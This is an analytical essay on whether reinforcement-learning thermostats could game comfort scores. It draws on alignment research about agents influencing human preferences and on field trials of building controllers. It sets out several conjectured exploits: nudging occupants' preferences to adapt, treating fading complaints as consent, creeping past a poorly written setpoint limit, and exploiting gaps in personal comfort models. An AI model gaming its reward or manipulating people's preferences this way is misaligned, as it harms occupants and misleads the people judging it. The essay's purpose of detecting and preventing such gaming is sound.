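Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has changed to fit what a person can get. The standard example is the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. If people come to like the temperature they are given, a designer has to decide whether to satisfy their old preferences or their new ones.

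Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem. In an ordinary RL problem the reward function stays fixed. In theirs it depends on the person's state of mind $\theta$, which the agent's actions can change. One natural objective scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, a_t \mid \theta_t).$$

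In this simplified form, $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is the action and $H$ is the number of steps the agent plans for. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases with two possible states of mind, this objective rewards influencing a person if the agent plans far enough ahead and the changed person yields more reward per step in the long run.

A hypothetical office shows how this works. Lowering the setpoint from 22 to 20 °C saves €3 a day. At first the occupants would pay €5 a day to avoid the cold, but after ten days they have adapted and would pay only €1. The change therefore loses €2 a day for ten days and gains €2 a day after that, so it pays off once the agent plans more than 20 days ahead. Other objectives from the paper give different answers:

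| Preferences that count | Setpoint chosen |
|---|---|
| Those people have each day | 20 °C if the agent plans more than 20 days ahead |
| Those they have at the end | 20 °C if the agent plans more than 10 days ahead |
| Those they had at the start | 22 °C |
| Those they would have had without the agent | 22 °C |
| Any they might have, none of which may be worse served than without the agent | 22 °C |

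Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious. The rule in the last row is one of their proposals, but doing nothing always satisfies it and may be the only option that does. Planning only a few steps ahead doesn't fully solve the problem either, because some kinds of influence bring reward immediately and do harm later. A heating controller also has to plan several hours ahead to warm a building by morning.

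Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that a rule that usually recommends inaction has little practical use. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and want designers to set limits on it. That seems right for buildings, because the old thermostat schedule also shaped what people were used to. One proposed limit is that a person should endorse the outcome, judged by their final preferences. But office workers who had adapted to 20 °C would endorse it, so this test would approve the change that the original occupants opposed. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system may shift people's preferences, which would catch the problem if someone could specify how large a shift is too large.

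The opposite risk is that a controller keeps people as they are. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that learns a user's values and in turn pulls the user towards what it has learned. They wrote the model for social values, but it fits a thermostat fairly well. Suppose the most suitable indoor temperature drifts with the season at a rate $v$, and people adjust to it at a rate $w$. The thermostat updates its estimate of their preference at a rate $\lambda$, and people get used to the temperature it provides at a rate $\alpha$. Leaving out social influence and chance, the equations settle at a gap between the suitable temperature and the one people prefer of

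$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

If the rates $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are equal, the thermostat doubles the gap. A faithful thermostat that updates slowly could therefore keep people used to winter temperatures well into spring.

### Can a controller shape its own evidence?

The worry about adaptation can be written as a short argument:

1. People's comfort reports track their welfare.
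2. Those reports adapt to the conditions people live in.
3. A controller shapes those conditions.
4. So a controller can shape the evidence by which its owners judge it.

Occupants report draughts and cold feet fairly well, but they can't report a CO₂ level they don't notice or mould hidden behind a cupboard. The wording of a question can change their answers too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether rewording a question could bring people's stated preferences closer to a chosen model. For one of its two models, the reworded question also produced better-aligned learned rewards. A landlord who asks "Is the temperature acceptable?" may get a more favourable answer than one who asks "Would you like it warmer?"

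The field studies behind the adaptive comfort model support the second premise, though much of the adaptation they found may come from people changing clothes and opening windows. People in those studies were also adapting to the weather, not to a controller that slowly lowered a setpoint. It is therefore uncertain how far a controller alone could shift people's preferences, and the shift may well be less than a degree or two.

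The third premise is true within limits. An office controller sets the temperature for perhaps eight hours a day, and the occupants then go home to rooms it doesn't control. A home controller has more influence, but people at home can usually override it.

The conclusion follows, but it shows only that a controller can shape its evidence. The controller gains from doing so only if its reward depends on what people say or do. An agent scored on a temperature band or PMV gets no credit when people adapt, because neither measure records adaptation. The worry therefore applies mainly to agents that learn from votes, complaints and overrides, since silence from people who have adapted also counts as success. The office example shows how this exploit would raise an agent's score, but it remains a conjecture because no study described so far shows an agent using it.

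### When adaptation does no harm

Adaptation may also have benefits. If people can be just as comfortable at 20 °C as at 22 °C after two weeks, heating to 22 °C wastes energy. When it is 5 °C outside, the lower setting cuts heat loss by about 12%. Some exposure to cold may also be healthy. In a 2015 trial by Hanssen, van Marken Lichtenbelt and colleagues, eight people with type 2 diabetes spent several hours a day at 14 to 15 °C, and after ten days their insulin sensitivity had risen by about 43%. The trial was very small and its rooms were much colder than an office, so it provides little evidence about the effects of 20 °C. But it does count against the assumption that a constant, neutral temperature is always best for the body.

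This reply is strong when people know about the change and can reverse it. A household that decides to get used to 20 °C has made its own trade-off. The reply is weaker when the controller lowers the temperature unannounced and treats fading complaints as consent. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a related distinction for AI systems that learn people's moral preferences, arguing that they should follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from deliberation, and may ignore others. Agreeing to try a cooler room involves deliberation in a way that merely getting used to one does not.

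### A cool room that nobody notices

Suppose an office has been at 19 °C since November and by January nobody mentions the temperature. Whether the occupants are worse off depends partly on what welfare is.

If welfare consists of how life feels, the cool room does little harm as long as nobody feels cold. But people can feel something without noticing it, as when a refrigerator stops humming and they realise the noise was bothering them. Someone who feels her shoulders relax when she walks into a warm café may have been mildly uncomfortable all morning without noticing, and a survey taken in the office would have missed her discomfort.

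If welfare consists of getting what one wants, whether a change improves it can depend on when one asks. The occupants wanted a warmer room in November but no longer did in January. Tomašev and colleagues cite a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew to weigh the values of a person's past, present and future selves. In the example of the lowered setpoint, the occupants value the change at −€2 a day before they adapt and +€2 a day afterwards. With equal weights these values cancel out, so the proposal can't determine whether the change is good for them unless someone chooses different weights.

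On the third account, some things are good for people whether or not they want or notice them, such as health and control over their surroundings. At 19 °C, a healthy adult is above the WHO minimum and probably loses little, but may work a bit more slowly. The loss is larger if nobody can change the setting. If the room is also damp and mould grows, the mould is a harm on this account as soon as it threatens anyone's lungs, whereas on the other two it is a harm only once people feel ill or learn about mould they would have wanted to avoid.

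A designer who chooses a comfort score also leans towards one of these accounts of welfare. Votes and overrides record what people want now, so they change as people adapt. PMV predicts how people feel but doesn't account for what they have got used to. A temperature band needn't depend on feelings or wishes. A lower limit of 20 °C would have ruled out the 19 °C office in January as well as in November.

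## How comfort has been checked in occupied buildings

To find out whether a comfort score is misleading, researchers have to run the controller in an occupied building and ask the occupants how they feel. Khabbazi and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on trials in real buildings. They judged that 71% of the trials used methods that may give unreliable estimates of performance. In the rest, cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. The evidence on comfort is much more limited, and in one of the best-known trials it comes from equipment readings.

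### Comfort inferred from operating limits

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that ran two chiller plants, which make the cold water that other equipment uses to cool the air. One plant served a university campus, the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the agent chose 12 settings, and its reward was minus the plant's energy use. Comfort affected the agent's choices only through limits, 59 on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. The agent discarded any action that broke a limit or that it predicted would break one, and chose from the rest mostly by predicted energy use.

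The agent and a rule-based controller from the equipment maker Trane ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Luo and colleagues say occupants stayed equally comfortable because the agent kept within the building managers' limits about as often as Trane's controller did. But they report no survey of occupants, so the claim depends on the managers having chosen the right limits. The team also relaxed some limits during the trial, after noticing that Trane's controller was taking actions that the agent's limits ruled out. That was a reasonable correction, but it changed the only measure of comfort partway through.

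Some of the saving was almost certainly real. In some conditions the agent ran the cooling towers harder, which made the chillers more efficient and needn't have changed the air in any room. But the reward counted only the plant's energy. Warmer chilled water saves energy at the plant, while fans elsewhere in the building may have to move more air to compensate. Whether either agent exploited this is unknown, but metering the whole building's energy use would settle it.

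Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, tested an agent in a real room at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with heated mannequins in place of occupants. The reward penalized energy use and every degree outside 21 to 22.5 °C. The agent couldn't change the room's setpoint, which stayed at 22 °C in working hours. It could only choose between two damper positions and two water temperatures.

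Over nine days the agent did well in mild weather, saving an estimated 16.8%, largely by bringing in cool outdoor air. Carbon dioxide also fell, although the reward did not include it. On a hot day the agent kept the water too warm while the room overheated, until a safety rule overrode it after an hour. Guo and colleagues suspect that the training data held too few hot days. The reward penalised the overheating, so this was poor control, not gaming. Because the test used mannequins instead of people, it could not show whether occupants would have minded the heat.

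### Trials that asked the occupants

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran an MPC and an RL agent for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. They count only 43 days of earlier RL trials in homes anywhere. Each controller adjusted the heat pump's thermostat every hour, aiming for the temperatures the residents had chosen, 20 °C by day and 18 °C from midnight to 6 am. A fixed rule blocked any setpoint below 17 °C.

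Compared with a constant setpoint, MPC saved 18.1% of the heat pump's energy and RL saved 20.9%. The 95% confidence intervals are 4 to 31% for MPC and 3 to 38% for RL, so the trial can't show which saved more. Part of the saving came from keeping the house colder. Indoor temperature averaged 19.9 °C under the constant setpoint, 19.1 °C under MPC and 18.3 °C under RL, while the residents' own schedule averages 19.5 °C. After adjustment for indoor temperature, the savings fell to 11.3% for MPC and 8.0% for RL.

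The residents could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and their answers did not affect the reward. They filled it in three times while the RL agent was in control. The first report came on the second day, when the agent let the house get cold. The other two came in mid-February, when the setpoint and the room were both at 18 °C, as the residents had requested for that hour. The discomfort penalty was zero both times, so it missed the discomfort they reported.

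It still doesn't show gaming, because the agent did badly on its own reward. The reward charged $3 an hour for each degree away from the target. The house averaged 1.2 °C below target, which comes to at least $86 a day. Holding 20 °C around the clock would have cost about $36 a day, all for being too warm at night. On one cold day the agent saved roughly $2 of electricity, and the reward's small charge for peak power couldn't make up the rest of the gap. The agent acted on a simplified internal objective. Daily updates were meant to bring that objective into line with the reward, and most of the agent's settings were still changing when the month ended.

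*Evaluating the Nest Learning Thermostat* (Park, 2017) reports four studies that Nest commissioned from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy. In one, a randomised trial of 278 homes, half received the thermostat, which cut winter gas use by about 5.6%. Both groups rated their comfort in midwinter and again at the end of winter. Comfort rose in both groups as the weather warmed, and somewhat more in the Nest homes (p = 0.065).

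Park concludes that the thermostat probably didn't reduce comfort, but doesn't claim that it improved comfort. Even this cautious conclusion has a weakness, because 118 Nest homes answered the final survey and only 78 other homes did. Some households had refused the thermostat at installation and dropped out, so the remaining Nest group probably liked the idea more than most people would.

A separate study covered Seasonal Savings, an optional feature that trims the temperature by fractions of a degree when the user is "deemed unlikely to notice" and stops if the user makes any adjustment. The feature saved a further 4.5% of heating gas among people who accepted it. A comfort survey would have been most useful here, because a controller could use this kind of slow drift to game a count of overrides. But the study measured only how long boilers ran, and the survey did not cover the feature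 because no home in the randomised trial had it switched on.

In *Experimental insights on CIRLEM*, Hosseini, Papadopoulos and colleagues ran an RL agent in eight rooms of a university building in Grenoble from April 2023 to March 2024. They report an 18% energy saving for the year, although the agent was working for only 59% of that time. Comfort and energy normally had equal weight in the reward, but comfort's weight dropped to 15% when energy use was in the top tenth of past values for the season.

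In the first version of the reward, the comfort score was 1 inside the band and 0.5 anywhere outside it. At times of high energy use, leaving the band therefore lowered the agent's reward by 0.075 points, which the agent could recover by cutting energy use by 9% from one step to the next. Once a room was outside the band, further drift brought no additional penalty. This exploit is shown by calculation. The reward has the same fault as the capped penalty that favours abandoning a room.

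The trial measured comfort better than the agent's reward did. Extra sensors stood close to people's desks, and occupants could answer a questionnaire twice a week or whenever they felt uncomfortable. But the answers weren't a fully independent check on the algorithm, because the team also used them to tune it. Occupants could also change the setpoint on a wall screen, but the agent overwrote their choice within 15 minutes.

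| Trial | Setting | Comfort in the reward | Comfort evidence from outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Two chiller plants, three months each | None, only operating limits | None reported |
| Guo and colleagues | One room with mannequins, nine days | Degrees outside a band | None possible |
| Mulayim and colleagues, RL | One house, 30 days | Distance from chosen temperature | Three reports of discomfort |
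| Park, randomised trial | 278 homes, one winter | Commercial product that learns users' preferences | Surveys before and after, 196 homes |
| Park, Seasonal Savings | About 10,000 homes, under four months | Commercial product, stops if users intervene | None |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Eight rooms, one year | Band, later an adaptive comfort formula | Questionnaire, also used for tuning |

### What the trials can show about gaming

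None of these trials caught a controller gaming its comfort score, and most had little chance of doing so. A survey needs about 290 independent answers under each controller to have a good chance of detecting a fall in satisfaction from 80% to 70%. That many answers could come from a campus but not from a single household.

Luo and colleagues alternated their controllers daily, which would have suited such a survey well because the same people could have rated both in similar weather. However, daily switching would hide slow effects, since people wouldn't adapt to a cooler room that returned to normal the next day. To look for gaming by gradual drift, researchers would have to leave each controller in place for weeks and compare many rooms or homes.

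Commercial interests also affect what gets measured. Luo and colleagues worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, and Nest paid for Park's studies. Their results may well be right, but a company selling energy savings has more reason to install another meter than to ask customers whether they are cold. Mulayim and colleagues deserve credit for publishing complaints about a controller they had built themselves.

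### Keeping a survey out of the reward

The simplest remedy is a survey that the agent never sees, so it can't learn to influence the answers. Two of the three reports from Indiana exposed discomfort that the reward had scored as zero, which shows that this can work even on a tiny scale.

The survey becomes a target again if the owner uses it to choose between controllers. Suppose a company tries 20 equally good versions of its software and collects 100 answers about each. If the true satisfaction rate is 80%, the best version will score about 87% by chance. The company would then install the luckiest version and advertise a seven-point improvement. If it surveyed the winner again, the new score would probably be close to 80%.

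People can also game a survey without changing the software. An owner could send it out in a mild week, or leave out the tenants who complain most. Setting the dates, wording and recipients before the trial begins prevents most of this.

### Scoring several proxies separately

An owner can also report several measures separately and set a minimum standard for each, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. Kelvin-hours in the worst room, carbon dioxide, overrides and survey answers would cover much of what a single comfort score leaves out.

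Checking comfort with several measures helps only if the measures can disagree. Mulayim and colleagues reported PPD as well as temperature, and it averaged 7.3% under the constant setpoint, 9.9% under MPC and 13.5% under RL. But they held clothing, activity and the other unknown inputs constant, so PPD only restated indoor temperature on another scale. If a designer derives several scores from one thermometer, an agent that manipulates its reading improves all of them.

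Having many measures also lets people choose the one that gives the best result. The Grenoble questionnaire asked about temperature in several ways. One rule for sorting the answers counted someone who felt "slightly cool" as finding the room acceptable. Another counted the same person as finding it unacceptable if she also said she would prefer it warmer. Both rules are defensible, so researchers should say in advance which one will decide the result.

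### Models of one person's comfort

Unlike PMV, a personal comfort model learns from one person's votes and the conditions when they voted, and predicts whether that person would like the room warmer, cooler or unchanged. In *Personal comfort models*, Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2018) built them for 38 office workers with heated and cooled chairs. The models' median accuracy was 73%, compared with 51% for PMV and the adaptive model.

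Accuracy can also overstate how well these models work. Liu, Schiavon and colleagues (2019), in *Personal thermal comfort models with wearable sensors*, followed 14 people for two to four weeks, and their models reached a median accuracy of 78%. But the median kappa, a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.24. People want no change most of the time, so a model can often be right without being good at recognising when somebody is cold.

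An agent that relies on such a model has an incentive to exploit conditions where the model lacks data. Suppose a woman has voted only at temperatures between 21 and 24 °C. At 19.5 °C her model has to extrapolate, and if it predicts "no change", the agent can save energy there without lowering its comfort score. Nobody has reported an agent doing this, so the exploit is a conjecture. A designer could block it by treating temperatures without votes as uncomfortable, but the agent would then seldom learn whether she likes any of them. In a shared room, better models of each person still don't determine whose preference should take priority.

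### Limits on the setpoint

Another remedy is to assume the score will be wrong and limit how much harm the error can do. If an agent may move the setpoint by at most one degree from what people asked for, a faulty score can make the room only about one degree too warm or too cool for them. The limit is easy to explain to a tenant and requires no model of comfort.

The trials show that a limit's effect on comfort depends heavily on its value and on what it restricts. In Indiana, the floor of 17 °C kept the house from getting dangerously cold but still allowed it to average 1.2 °C below what the residents wanted. At Berkeley, the agent had no control over the setpoint, but the room still overheated because the agent chose the wrong water temperature. A limit on the setpoint restricts only the target temperature, and the room may end up warmer or colder. A hard limit on room temperature, like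 those Liebeskind and colleagues tested, deals with that problem but still relies on the thermometer.

An agent can also get around a badly written limit. If the rule lets it lower the setpoint by 0.25 °C a week from the current value, the room can be three degrees colder after 12 weeks without violating the rule. Measuring the limit from the temperature people last chose prevents this. Resetting the room to that temperature every few weeks also prevents it, and would show whether people had adapted or had merely stopped complaining.

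### Letting people correct the room themselves

A designer can also reduce the need for a good comfort score by letting people fix their own discomfort. A desk fan or a heated chair changes conditions for only one person. *A review of the corrective power of personal comfort systems* (Zhang, Arens and Zhai, 2015) compared such devices by the difference between the room temperatures at which a person feels the same with and without the device. Cooling devices made up for rooms 1 to 6 °C too warm, and heating devices for rooms 2 to 10 °C too cold.

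Heated and cooled chairs can greatly increase satisfaction. In *Occupant comfort and behavior* (2019), Kim, Bauman and colleagues report that 37 office workers in California used such chairs for six months, and that satisfaction reached 96%. In the large survey of mostly North American offices, 38% of people were satisfied with the temperature. The comparison isn't strict, since people with a new chair may answer generously, but the gap is too wide for generosity to explain much of it.

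The chairs use at most about 16 W for heating, compared with 1,500 W for a typical under-desk heater. Relaxing the whole room's temperature limits saves more energy. Hoyt, Arens and Zhang (2015), in *Extending air temperature setpoints*, simulated offices and found that raising the cooling setpoint from 22.2 to 25 °C cut HVAC energy by 27% on average. Even wider temperature ranges, which would need fans or personal devices, saved 32 to 73%, depending on the climate. Kent and colleagues (2023), in *Energy savings and thermal comfort in a zero energy office building with fans in Singapore*, found some support for this in a real building. Raising the setpoint from 24 to 26.5 °C and adding fans saved about a third of the energy without making people less comfortable.

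Whether the devices pay for themselves depends mostly on their price. Suppose HVAC energy costs €10 per square metre a year and each worker has 12 m². A 30% saving is then worth €36 per worker a year. A €30 desk fan would pay for itself within the first year, while a €500 heated chair would take about 14 years, before counting electricity and repairs. An employer might still buy the chair to make workers more comfortable.

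Agents can still game comfort metrics when occupants have personal devices. An agent given a wider temperature band will still hold the room at the edge that uses the least energy and rely on the chairs to make up the difference. That is fair to someone who has a chair, but not to a visitor or a cleaner. The energy meter also has to include the devices, for the same reason as with desk heaters. A designer who notices that chair use reveals discomfort may be tempted to add it to the reward, but then an unused chair would count as comfort even if it was broken.

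Working thermostats are cheaper because most buildings already have them, but the changes people make have to last. In the Ottawa trial, the zone whose occupants preferred warmer temperatures stayed warmer. In Grenoble, anyone who turned up the heating had at most 15 minutes before the agent took over again. Keeping a manual change until the end of the day would fix that, but it would waste some heat when a person sets 24 °C and goes home at noon. Ten people sharing a thermostat would still have to agree on a setting, a problem that a fan on each desk largely avoids.
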